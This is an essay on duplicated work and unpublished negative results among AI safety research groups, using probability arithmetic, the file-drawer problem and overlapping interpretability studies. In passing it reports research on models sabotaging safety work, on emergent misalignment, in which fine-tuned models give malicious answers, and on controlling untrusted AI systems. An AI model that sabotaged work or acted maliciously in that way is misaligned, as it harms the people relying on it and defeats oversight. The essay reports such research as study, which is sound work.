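# Duplicated effort and unshared negative results among AI safety research groups

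## What counts as duplicated work and as a negative result?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Researchers devise ways to train models to behave well, monitor what they do, and examine how they work internally. They work in company teams, nonprofits, fellowship programmes, universities and government institutes, and nobody sees everything the others have tried. So two groups sometimes build the same technique within a few months of each other, or one group spends months on an idea that another has already tested and dropped without telling anyone. Both take up researchers' time, though some repetition is worthwhile, and using the one word "duplication" for all of it causes a good deal of confusion.

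*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) listed about 70 technical AI safety organisations with about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers, twice its author's estimate for 2022. The figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and one reader argued from the pattern of past revisions that the true number was probably 50 to 100 per cent higher. More than half of the listed organisations have five people or fewer.

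### Who does the research, and where the results appear

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment Science team that studies how to steer and control future AI systems and how to evaluate their risks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which had ten people in the 2025 headcount. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models and publishes its own research.

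MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London, pairs fellows with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Another cohort finished on 4 December 2026, as MATS moved to three cohorts a year. MATS counts more than 215 research publications over four years. One of the groups that take fellows is the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematically grounded explanations of how neural networks behave.

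These groups overlap more than you would guess from a list of them. At the start of the summer programme, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects to some of the fellows, who get about a week to try projects out before they choose. Anyone who attends learns a good deal about what other groups are working on and, presumably, something about what has not worked, while a doctoral student elsewhere has to rely on what people write down.

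Safety researchers publish some of their written work as papers, at conferences or on preprint servers. Shorter pieces go on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that many safety researchers read. Companies also run research blogs. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries early findings that the team does not think warrant full publication, as well as research notes, which are short, informal write-ups not meant as full papers. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook and promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing*, the forum post that introduced the blog, a member of OpenAI's alignment team recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected, often too short or informal for the main company blog and so with nowhere to be published.

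Companies also publish system cards with new models to describe their safety and alignment properties. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In the card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and reported outside testing by the evaluation group METR.

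A result can be public and still go unseen. Most people who do not follow a company will miss a finding deep inside its 200-page system card, and one reader of *Announcing* asked OpenAI to copy its posts to the forums, where the reader would be more likely to see them. Other results never become public. Arb Research's third annual review of the field covered every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every Alignment Forum post. Because the review concentrated on papers and blog posts and used only public information, Arb warned that its picture was off by some unknown factor.

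### When is repeated work duplicated effort?

Duplicated effort is work that answers a question another group has already answered or is answering, and that adds little to the answer. Two projects can share a topic without duplicating each other. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 on removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from its models' training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on filtering the training data of protein models whose weights anyone can download. AISI wanted to know whether filtering works in a different kind of system and survives further training by a user, which Anthropic's experiment could not have shown.

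In most cases, whether work counts as duplicated depends on whether the earlier work was finished when the later group began, and on whether the later group knew about it. Suppose a company team trains a linear probe to detect when a model is lying. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Four things might then happen.

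- Replication: deliberately repeating a known result to check it. A university group reads the company's paper and trains the same kind of probe on another model, to see whether it still catches lies.

- Concurrent discovery: two or more groups reaching the same finding or technique at about the same time without building on each other. A nonprofit has been training its own lie-detecting probe that same spring, and the two papers come out a fortnight apart.

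- Unknowing repetition of finished work. A fellow spends the autumn building the probe, half a year after the company finished, because the company's write-up never left its internal drive.

- Knowing competition. A rival company hears about the project at a conference and puts three people on the same problem, hoping to publish first.

Historians and sociologists of science have long known about unplanned duplication. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote of thousands of recorded instances and cited a 1922 list of about 150. He also pointed out that people had for centuries been independently noticing that discoveries are made more than once. As early as 1828, followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon complained that scientists risked repeating experiments because they had no inventory of what others had found.

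Merton called both simultaneous discoveries and later rediscoveries "multiples". An assessment of waste should separate them because they have different remedies. If the company had published its probe in the spring, the fellow could have spent the autumn on something else. Publication would have saved the nonprofit much less work, because it was already halfway through. Publication also doesn't help when groups already know about each other's work. The competitors in the race to find the structure of DNA, for example, watched each other closely. Merton's *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1968) drew on James Watson's account of that race.

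*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim. Agreement has to raise confidence in the claim, and disagreement has to lower it. This is stricter than the everyday definition, repeating a study's procedure, which the paper rejects. Many studies called replications don't meet the second requirement, because the researchers would explain away a failure as a difference in conditions. The definition also requires researchers to commit in advance to taking either outcome seriously, which the fellow in the invented case cannot do for a result the fellow has never heard of.

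None of the four is always duplicated effort. A tenth check of a well-confirmed result may add almost nothing, but an unknowing repetition may rescue a finding that everyone had overlooked. Merton made this point by distinguishing redundant discoveries from superfluous ones. An extra discovery is redundant but not necessarily superfluous, because it may confirm the finding and make other scientists more likely to notice it.

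### What is a negative result?

Many machine learning papers propose a method and compare it with existing ones. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which urges the field to publish more of its failures, bases its definition of a negative result on this practice. According to the paper, the usual null hypothesis is that a new method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on problems that matter for it. A result is positive if researchers can reject this hypothesis and negative if they cannot.

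The definition covers both new methods that fail to beat established ones and established methods that do worse than expected. Karl and colleagues think that failures of established methods are better regarded and published more often. A famous example, a 1994 paper by Bengio and others on vanishing gradients (the fading of the training signal in recurrent networks), led to a new network design that avoided the problem. The best documented negative results in AI safety also concern a method that many groups had already adopted, a tool for interpreting networks called the sparse autoencoder.

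The definition needs adjusting for safety research. Safety researchers often care less about predictive performance than about other outcomes, which may include whether a monitor catches sabotage or whether a capability they removed stays removed. More seriously, "cannot reject" covers too much, because a tiny or noisy experiment cannot reject the null hypothesis either. A negative result in the narrower sense is a competent test in which a method did not work, or did no better than a baseline, meaning a simpler or standard method. Karl and colleagues propose much the same restriction in their reply to critics, writing that a negative result can have value if the design was sound, the analysis good and the experiment "capable of sufficient discrimination to produce confident results".

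In an invented example, the baseline is the lie-detecting probe, which catches 80 lies out of 100, while a more elaborate detector catches 84 out of another 100. The gain is 4 percentage points, but the samples are so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to about 15 points better. The test is inconclusive because the new detector could be substantially better or worse than the probe. If each detector were instead tested on 10,000 lies and they caught 80.0 and 80.2 per cent, the interval would run from about 0.9 points worse to 1.3 points better. Neither experiment rejects the null hypothesis, but only the larger one gives other groups a reason not to pursue the elaborate detector.

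A large sample does not fix a badly executed test, such as one where a bug fed the detector the wrong activations or nobody tuned its settings. Some object that negative results may come from such mistakes. Karl and colleagues reply that a careless experimenter can just as easily produce a false success, for instance by picking favourable datasets. That is a fair point, but they also grant that people often associate coding errors with negative results in particular. The association is reasonable, because a bug is far more likely to break a working method than to make a useless one look good. A reported failure therefore needs stronger evidence that the test was run competently. Karl and colleagues accordingly ask for open and readable code, especially when the failure is surprising.

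Even a carefully obtained negative result may hold only under certain conditions. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's experiment with frog hearts, which showed that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat it, including some by Loewi, failed until researchers realised that the season mattered. The original experiment used winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. In AI safety, the hidden condition might be the model, the training data or the behaviour under study, so a negative result applies only to the settings in which somebody tested the method.

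Finding nothing is not always a negative result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four advanced models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instance. This is a null finding about the models. It would be a negative result about the evaluation method only if the models had sabotaged the work and the method had missed it. UK AISI's study of protein models had mixed results, because data filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily last once someone trained the model further.

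### The file drawer

Unreported results are usually called the "file drawer problem", a term from psychology. Rosenthal (1979), *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, observed that nobody can tell how many studies researchers have conducted but never reported. By convention, psychologists accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If researchers ran 100 studies of an effect that does not exist, about five would pass this test by luck. In the extreme case the paper described, journals publish only those five and the rest stay in file drawers, so people who read only the journals see none of the failures.

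Rosenthal offered this as the extreme view, not as an estimate. The paper's practical contribution was a way to calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion, which puts a bound on the damage without finding the unpublished studies. The method suits a literature with many comparable studies of one effect, which AI safety seldom has.

The file drawer consists of finished but unreported results, most of them negative. Strictly, the term excludes a lot of failed research, in which somebody tries an idea for a week, sees nothing and moves on. Such an attempt is rarely a competent test, but hearing about it might still save the next person a week.

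Rosenthal worried that leaving results in the drawer makes published conclusions look stronger than they are. Karl and colleagues also worry about wasted work, and make two claims that apply to AI safety as much as to the rest of machine learning. The first is that groups repeat each other's successes. With so many researchers, they argue, people even in specialised subfields are bound to study the same problems and find the same methods. Their example is GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. They regard this as a small problem that at worst produces a pair of similar papers. The second claim, which troubles them more, is that groups repeat each other's failures because nobody reported them. They liken the field to a reinforcement learning algorithm that receives no negative feedback. They give no example of a repeated failure, and examples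 are hard to find because two failed attempts at the same idea may both be unpublished.

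## How does an unreported failure cost other groups time?

An unreported failure can waste other groups' time in two ways. They may repeat the experiment, or they may build on a method that looks better than it is because its developers published only the successes. Simple arithmetic shows how much time each could waste and what that amount depends on. The inputs about research groups are illustrative, not measured.

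### Redundant attempts

Suppose each of n groups independently has probability p of trying the same idea, such as a new way to train a lie detector. Each attempt takes time c. The idea does not work, and one competent attempt would be enough to show that.

On average, np groups try the idea. Somebody had to find out, so the first attempt is useful, and the number of redundant attempts is one less than the total. The exception is when nobody tries, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. There are then zero redundant attempts, not minus one, so the average needs a correction of (1 − p)^n. The expected redundant cost is:

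c(np − 1 + (1 − p)^n)

If ten groups each have a 30 per cent chance of trying the idea, three will try it on average, and there is a 2.8 per cent chance that none will. Ten is plausible for a single subfield, since *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten organisations under interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Every attempt after the first is redundant, so the expected number of redundant attempts is 3 − 1 + 0.028, or about 2.0. If each attempt takes three researcher-months (one person working for three months), the redundant attempts take 6.1 researcher-months on average.

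The expected loss depends heavily on how obvious the idea is. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of trying it, the expected loss is about one researcher-month, compared with 15 researcher-months if the chance is 60 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from ideas that many groups would think of.

Real groups don't choose independently. They share mentors and read the same forums, so some ideas occur to many of them and others to nobody. Suppose each group has a 60 per cent chance of trying a fashionable idea and no chance of trying an unfashionable one, and half of all ideas are fashionable. The average probability is still 30 per cent, but the average loss per idea rises from 6.1 to 7.5 researcher-months. Informal conversation reduces this loss, because a group that hears that an idea failed can skip it.

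Publishing the first failure would save only part of this time, because it can't prevent attempts that begin before the first group could have published. Say one group starts in January, finishes at the end of March and posts a write-up at the end of April. A group that started in March has nearly finished by then, but a group planning to start in September can do something else. If half of the redundant attempts begin late enough, publication saves about three of the six researcher-months.

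Whether half is reasonable depends on how quickly results come out. If three groups start at random times within the same year, and the first publishes its result four months after starting, about 52 per cent of the redundant attempts start late enough to be avoidable. If publication takes eight months, the figure falls to about 15 per cent. A quick research note would therefore prevent far more repetition than a paper that spends months in review. The note might also persuade a group halfway through the same work to stop, which this calculation ignores.

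The net saving is the time other groups save minus the time spent reporting the failure and looking for the report. A note that takes two weeks to write would save about six times that, if finding and reading it took almost no time. A paper that takes an extra three months would only break even. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense as long as finding an old failure took more effort than trying again, and that language models have changed this by making it easy to search a huge number of records. The argument is conceptual, without new data. It seems right about searching, but AI also makes many experiments easier to run again, so it's not obvious that the comparison has shifted as far as Lee thinks.

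### How much should one failure teach?

The formula assumes that one competent attempt shows whether a method works. Real attempts are less conclusive, and how much others should learn from a failure depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the method does work.

In a hypothetical case, a strong team tests 100 proposed methods, of which 50 work. The team gets a working method to succeed 80 per cent of the time and never mistakes a useless method for a working one. It will report 40 successes and 60 failures, and 10 of the failures will be methods that work. Someone who gave a method a 50 per cent chance of working should therefore lower that to 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent, on hearing that this team failed with it.

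Suppose a weaker team tried the same 100 methods and got a working method to succeed only 20 per cent of the time. It would report 10 successes and 90 failures, and 40 of the failures would be methods that work. After one of its failures, the estimated chance that the method works should therefore fall only to 40 in 90, or about 44 per cent. About seven independent failures by such teams would be as strong evidence against a method as one failure by the strong team. If the weaker teams all used the same faulty code, their failures would not be independent and would be weaker evidence.

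Readers often cannot tell which sort of team they are dealing with. If they think the two are equally likely, a failure should lower their belief to about 33 per cent. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* similarly argues, about a proposed registry of safety experiments, that a failed project provides almost no evidence unless readers think the team carried it out competently. The post therefore suggests a minimum standard for entries, but raises the concern that reviewing them would be a poor use of expert time.

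Lee proposes sorting failures by whether the method was flawed, a sound experiment found nothing, or nobody can tell which. A bare "we tried this and it didn't work" usually belongs in the last category. It would be much more useful to others if the team also reported what it tuned, which models it used and whether its code could reproduce a known success.

Without a report, most people still put the chance that the method works at 50 per cent. If a newcomer knew that ten strong teams had each had a 30 per cent chance of trying it, and that any of them would have published a success, the lack of a paper should lower that estimate to about 6 per cent. But newcomers rarely know how many teams have tried a method, and there would also be no paper if nobody had thought of it.

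Even at 17 per cent, a second attempt can be worthwhile if success matters enough. So one or both of the "redundant" attempts in the earlier example may have been reasonable, and 6.1 researcher-months overestimates the waste if the first attempt was weak.

### When a weak method looks strong

Unreported failures can also mislead people who never intended to repeat the experiment. They read the published successes, conclude that a method works and start building on it.

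*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments that bear on it rather than exact repeats. A test comes out positive with probability α if the claim is false, and negative with probability β if it is true. Researchers publish positive and negative results at different rates.

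Readers see only published results. They know the two error rates and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but do not allow for unpublished negative results. Testing continues until belief in the claim rises above an upper threshold and the community accepts it as fact, or falls below a lower threshold and the community rejects it. These thresholds are 99.9 and 0.1 per cent under the paper's strict standard, and 90 and 10 per cent under the lax one.

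The main example sets the false-positive rate (α) at 0.05 and the false-negative rate (β) at 0.4. A positive result is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.6 against 0.05), so each one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies those odds by 0.42 (0.4 against 0.95), so it takes nearly three published negatives to cancel one published positive.

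Suppose researchers test a false claim 200 times and publish all the positive results. On average, 10 tests will be positive and 190 negative. The table shows what a reader who initially thought the claim was as likely to be true as false would conclude. In the model, testing would stop much earlier, but belief would tend to move in the same direction.

| Share of negative results published | Positive results seen | Negative results seen | What the reader concludes |
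|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19 | More than 4,000 to 1 that the false claim is true |
| 20% | 10 | 38 | About 3,000 to 1 that it is false |

Nissen and colleagues find a similar threshold. With these error rates and the strict standard, the community will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. It almost always accepts true claims, whatever the publication rate, so nearly all the damage comes from accepting false ones.

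In the model, demanding more evidence often doesn't reduce the risk of accepting a false claim. If the average published result strengthens belief in the claim, waiting for more results strengthens it further. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, stricter standards bring no benefit once the publication rate for negative results drops below about 10 per cent. With α at 0.25, they make false acceptance more likely at any publication rate below about 30 per cent.

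Careless or selective analysis can lead a community to accept false claims even if it publishes every negative result. This can happen when readers believe the false positive rate is 5 per cent but it is actually 25 per cent. In machine learning, a weak baseline can have this effect, because almost any method looks good next to it. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. 93 per cent of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims rested on weak baselines.

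In medicine, publication rates for negative results have been as low as the model requires. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Companies and researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive. Of 24 negative trials, they published only 3 as negative and presented another 5 as if they were positive. These trials could be counted because they were registered. Most AI safety experiments have no such record, so nobody can simply look up the equivalent figure.

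Some of the model's simplifying assumptions probably exaggerate the problem. Real researchers lose interest in claims that produce conflicting results, so a false claim may be dropped without ever being accepted or rejected. It may also conflict with other findings, which prompts researchers to re-examine it. Negative results may also become easier to publish as a claim becomes popular, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this last effect to the model, false claims were accepted much less often, though some still were.

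Other features of the model suit AI safety fairly well. It concerns modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies, and a claim such as "this kind of probe catches lies" may get fewer. At the error rates in the example, one positive result raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 50 to 92 per cent, enough to meet the lax standard. A couple of early successes could therefore persuade other groups to adopt a method before anyone publishes a failure.

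Earlier modelling work found that selective publication can be more efficient, partly because a larger literature is harder to search. Nissen and colleagues reply that such benefits arise because writing and reading papers takes effort, or because readers use the evidence badly. In their own model, publishing more negative results always helps, but the model leaves out the effort of writing and reading. I think this supports publishing quick reports of competent work that failed, especially when a method is becoming popular, rather than publishing everything.

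Groups could easily lose more time this way than through redundant attempts. If a misleading literature led four groups to each spend six months building on a method that doesn't work, they would lose 24 researcher-months, about four times the 6.1 in the earlier example.

### How much research time is at stake?

The most recent detailed headcount is still *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that there are about 600 technical researchers. Its fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year would imply roughly 750 by the end of 2026, or more like 1,100 to 1,500 if the critic who suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent was right. The paper also acknowledges that its method may miss large numbers of company staff who work on safety only some of the time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe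 might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred.

Paper counts suggest a larger field than the headcount does. Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences for *Whose Safety?*, which argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when there were about 1,300 of them. That is about two papers for every researcher in the headcount, not counting blog posts or unpublished projects. Silva's category is broad and includes work on securing models against misuse, but many of the authors probably work outside the organisations in the headcount. They can also repeat a failure, and they are less likely to hear about it in conversation.

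Six hundred researchers work 7,200 researcher-months a year. If one idea leads to 6.1 months of redundant work, that is less than 0.1 per cent of the total. About 12 such ideas a year would waste 1 per cent of the field's time, and about 60 would waste 5 per cent. Prompt publication might save only half of the wasted time, so the avoidable loss would reach 5 per cent only with about 120 such ideas a year. These figures exclude the time that groups spend building on weak methods.

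The share of time lost is larger within a subfield. The ten interpretability organisations in the headcount together have about 120 researchers, so a dozen such ideas in interpretability would use up about 5 per cent of their year. The loss also grows as groups are added. The number of technical safety organisations has been rising by about 24 per cent a year, and going from ten groups to twelve raises the expected time spent on redundant attempts at each idea by 29 per cent if each group remains as likely to try it.

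Lee also cites Chalmers and Glasziou's estimate that 85 per cent of research investment is avoidably wasted. That estimate is weak evidence about the loss here because it concerns medical research and covers many kinds of waste besides repeated failures. The arithmetic above suggests a much smaller figure unless repeated failures are very common or many groups build on methods that don't work.

Lost time also affects some researchers more than others, which an average does not show. Three researcher-months is 5 per cent of a year's work for a five-person organisation, but slightly more than the whole fellowship for someone on a 12-week programme.

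## How often do safety groups unknowingly repeat each other's work?

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI safety researchers how often they have repeated another group's work, or a tally of overlapping projects. The figures of 12 or 60 repeated failures a year in the arithmetic above are therefore only scenarios. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* complained that the field had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, or of "what is abandoned and why". Arb Research tracks some failed ideas, but only those that left a public trace.

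Some people suspect that overlap is common. The undated forum post *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* describes its author's impression that many people in machine learning were coming up with very similar ideas. To check, the author plotted Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries over time. The count rose with population and showed no distinct periods, so the author called the exercise inconclusive.

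The available evidence is partial. Researchers have confirmed in writing that a few projects overlapped, studies of other sciences have measured how often scientists are beaten to a result, and one think tank has mapped which safety topics companies publish on.

### Overlaps that the researchers confirm

In at least three cases, someone involved has written that two groups did similar work in parallel. All three concern the inner workings of language models.

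The earliest of these cases involves sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a meaning people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., September 2023) applied the method to language models. About three weeks later, Anthropic's interpretability team published very similar work. Robert Huben, a member of the Cunningham team, compared the two in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) and believed that both teams were pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

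Both teams trained their autoencoders to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features. Cunningham's team studied the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a model's layers, in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Anthropic studied a different component of a much smaller, one-layer model, and trained on 800 times as much text. Together, the teams showed that the method worked in two different parts of a model.

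The second case began with a defect of sparse autoencoders called feature absorption. In a large autoencoder, a feature that responds to female names may stop responding to "Lily" once a more specialised feature covers that name. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, December 2024) proposed training nested autoencoders together, so that the general features have to work without the specialised ones. A member of another team commented that their team had been working on something very similar and would publish the following week, and offered to collaborate, or at least coordinate to avoid duplicating work.

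A week later, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) presented the same idea under the same name and stated that the two teams had worked independently and in parallel. Both teams had adapted a 2022 technique called Matryoshka representation learning, which helps explain the shared name.

Nabeshima had used a tiny model trained on simple stories, and listed tests on more realistic models as future work. The other team had already run some on a Google model with about two billion parameters. The absorption rate was about 0.03 with the new method and about 0.29 with large standard autoencoders. The teams disagreed about whether to reorder the features during training. Nabeshima did and the other team did not, but Nabeshima later rechecked the evidence that reordering helped and was no longer confident in it. By March 2025 the two sides had written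 a joint paper, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

The third case concerns emergent misalignment. Early in 2025, Betley and others found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In June, two groups reported what changes inside the model when this happens.

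In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a "direction" for misalignment from an open 14-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. They did this by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Removing the same direction from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports also reduced misalignment, cutting the share of misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent.

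*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o. The team found a feature they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues describe the other group's work as concurrent and as corroborating their own. They also thought the autoencoder had helped them progress faster than simpler methods would have, although the other group had found a direction with similar effects by subtraction. This comparison of methods was unplanned, and it is loose because the models differed.

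OpenAI announced these results on 18 June in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The post linked to four pieces of concurrent research and recommended Turner's models to others working on the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats the two groups' findings as part of a "convergent literature", but argues that earlier work had extracted the direction from models that were already misaligned, and that the groups' agreement therefore could not show whether the direction was a cause that existed before training or only a description of its result.

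| Date and groups | Gap | What overlapped | What differed | Shared people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2023: Cunningham and colleagues; Anthropic | About 3 weeks | Sparse autoencoders on language models, with the same kind of training objective | Part of the model studied; 10 million against 8 billion training tokens (word fragments) | No shared authors, but according to Huben both followed a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and others. Sharkey was on the Cunningham team. |
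| December 2024: Nabeshima; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | About 1 week | Nested autoencoders to reduce absorption; the name | Size of the model; random against fixed sizes for the nested groups | No shared authors, and no adviser whom both thank. Joint paper within about three months. |
| June 2025: Soligo and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | A few days | An internal direction that controls emergent misalignment | Open model and subtraction; GPT-4o and a sparse autoencoder | No shared authors |

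Several groups also developed inoculation prompting at about the same time. This technique adds a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model does not learn to show it unprompted.

These cases show that close overlap happens, but they can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many projects had no close counterpart or had one that neither group mentioned. In each case, both groups were responding to the same publication, which had come out a few months to a year before. The 2022 report prompted the first pair, a September 2024 paper describing absorption prompted the second, and the discovery of emergent misalignment prompted the third. Overlap therefore probably comes in bursts after a prominent result, so a count taken in a quiet year would be too low.

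In each pair, one team also had a link to MATS. MATS fellows may be especially likely to pick popular topics, or they may just be more willing than company staff to say on a forum that someone else had the same idea. Three cases are too few to tell.

Faster publication would have saved little time in any of these cases, since the second group had nearly finished when the first one published. To avoid the overlap, the groups would have needed to know each other's plans months earlier. The overlap may still have been useful, because each second study tested a different model.

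### How often do other scientists get beaten to a result?

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American academic scientists about competition. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, describe the sample as 1,947 people drawn at random from six fields, including mathematics, physics and biology. Hagstrom analysed 1,718 of them in *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60 per cent said that another scientist had published a discovery ahead of them at least once in their careers, and about a third worried that it would happen to their current work. Scientists who published a lot were more likely to have had this happen.

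Hill and Stein (2025) came much closer to measuring a rate per project in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive records the date but keeps the data hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent.

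The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Hagstrom asked about whole careers, while Hill and Stein estimated a 3 per cent chance of losing a race between submission and publication on a single project. A scientist who ran that risk on 30 separate projects would have a 60 per cent chance of losing at least once, and one with ten projects would have a 26 per cent chance. The 60 per cent figure is close to Hagstrom's partly by luck, since the fields and definitions differ. Still, most scientists can be beaten at least once in their careers even if overlap is rare in any given project.

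Scientists also overestimate the risk. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose such a race, and the average answer was 27 per cent, nine times the measured figure. Safety researchers would probably also overestimate the chance that someone else is doing the same work, so it would be better for a survey to ask what happened to particular projects.

AI safety groups probably duplicate each other's work less often than structural biology groups do. A protein has one structure, so two teams working on it are answering the same question. Safety research is more open-ended, and two teams rarely run identical experiments. Structural biology is also unusually secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication, and most teams that lost a race found out near the end. Safety researchers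 often post results within weeks of finishing.

Other differences, however, make duplication more likely. Shared mentors and forums make similar ideas more likely, and the links can be very close. Nabeshima, for example, acknowledges one member of each of the two teams that had worked on sparse autoencoders in 2023. Many safety experiments also need only an open model and some rented computing time, so several groups can start within days of reading the same paper.

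Hagstrom's figure is also 60 years old, and scientists' habits have changed a great deal since. Hong and Walsh compared his survey with a smaller one from 1998, using the three fields that both covered. The share of scientists who would not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work had risen from 49 to 72 per cent, and in experimental biology it had reached 87 per cent. The strongest predictor of secrecy was concern about being beaten to a result. Industry funding went with more secrecy, while having collaborators in industry seemed to go with less. Safety research has a lot of both, so it isn't clear whether to adjust Hagstrom's figure up or down.

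More importantly, both studies cover only successes. Hagstrom asked about discoveries, and Hill and Stein counted solved structures. Neither measured how often two groups tried the same thing and failed, so the 5 per cent is at best a rough guide to how often successful projects duplicate each other.

### Shared topics at three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They then assigned each paper to the research approach that fitted it best.

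| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how networks compute) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned models for study) | 1 |

The top two approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. Two papers picked at random would have a 23 per cent chance of belonging to the same approach, but this is a poor estimate of how often papers repeat each other, because one approach can include very different work. "Enhancing human feedback", for example, covers both having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge and having a model grade answers against written principles. Papers on these two methods share an aim but hardly any experiments.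 Two papers on the same question could also end up under different approaches, because each paper went under only one.

Delaney and colleagues wanted the map to help funders avoid wasting money on work that companies were going to do anyway. It is less suited to measuring repetition. It excludes anything the companies did not publish as a paper. The team acknowledges that this may be a significant limitation, since companies sometimes keep safety research private for commercial or security reasons.

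The map is also out of date. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling untrusted AI systems, which means using them safely even if they are misaligned. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed all three as working on this. A topic can go from apparently neglected to crowded in under two years, and groups planning projects during that time could easily be unaware of each other's plans.

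### Why a count of published papers would be wrong

Counting the pairs of papers that independently reported the same result would miss nearly all repeated failures, because a pair shows up in the literature only if both groups publish.

In a hypothetical example, groups decide independently what to publish, and they publish 90 per cent of their successes and 10 per cent of their failures. If two groups do the same work and both succeed, both results become public 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If both fail, both results become public only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A count of published duplicates would therefore include about 40 of 50 repeated successes and probably none or one of 50 repeated failures. Even if groups published a third of their failures, the count would include only about a ninth of the repeated ones.

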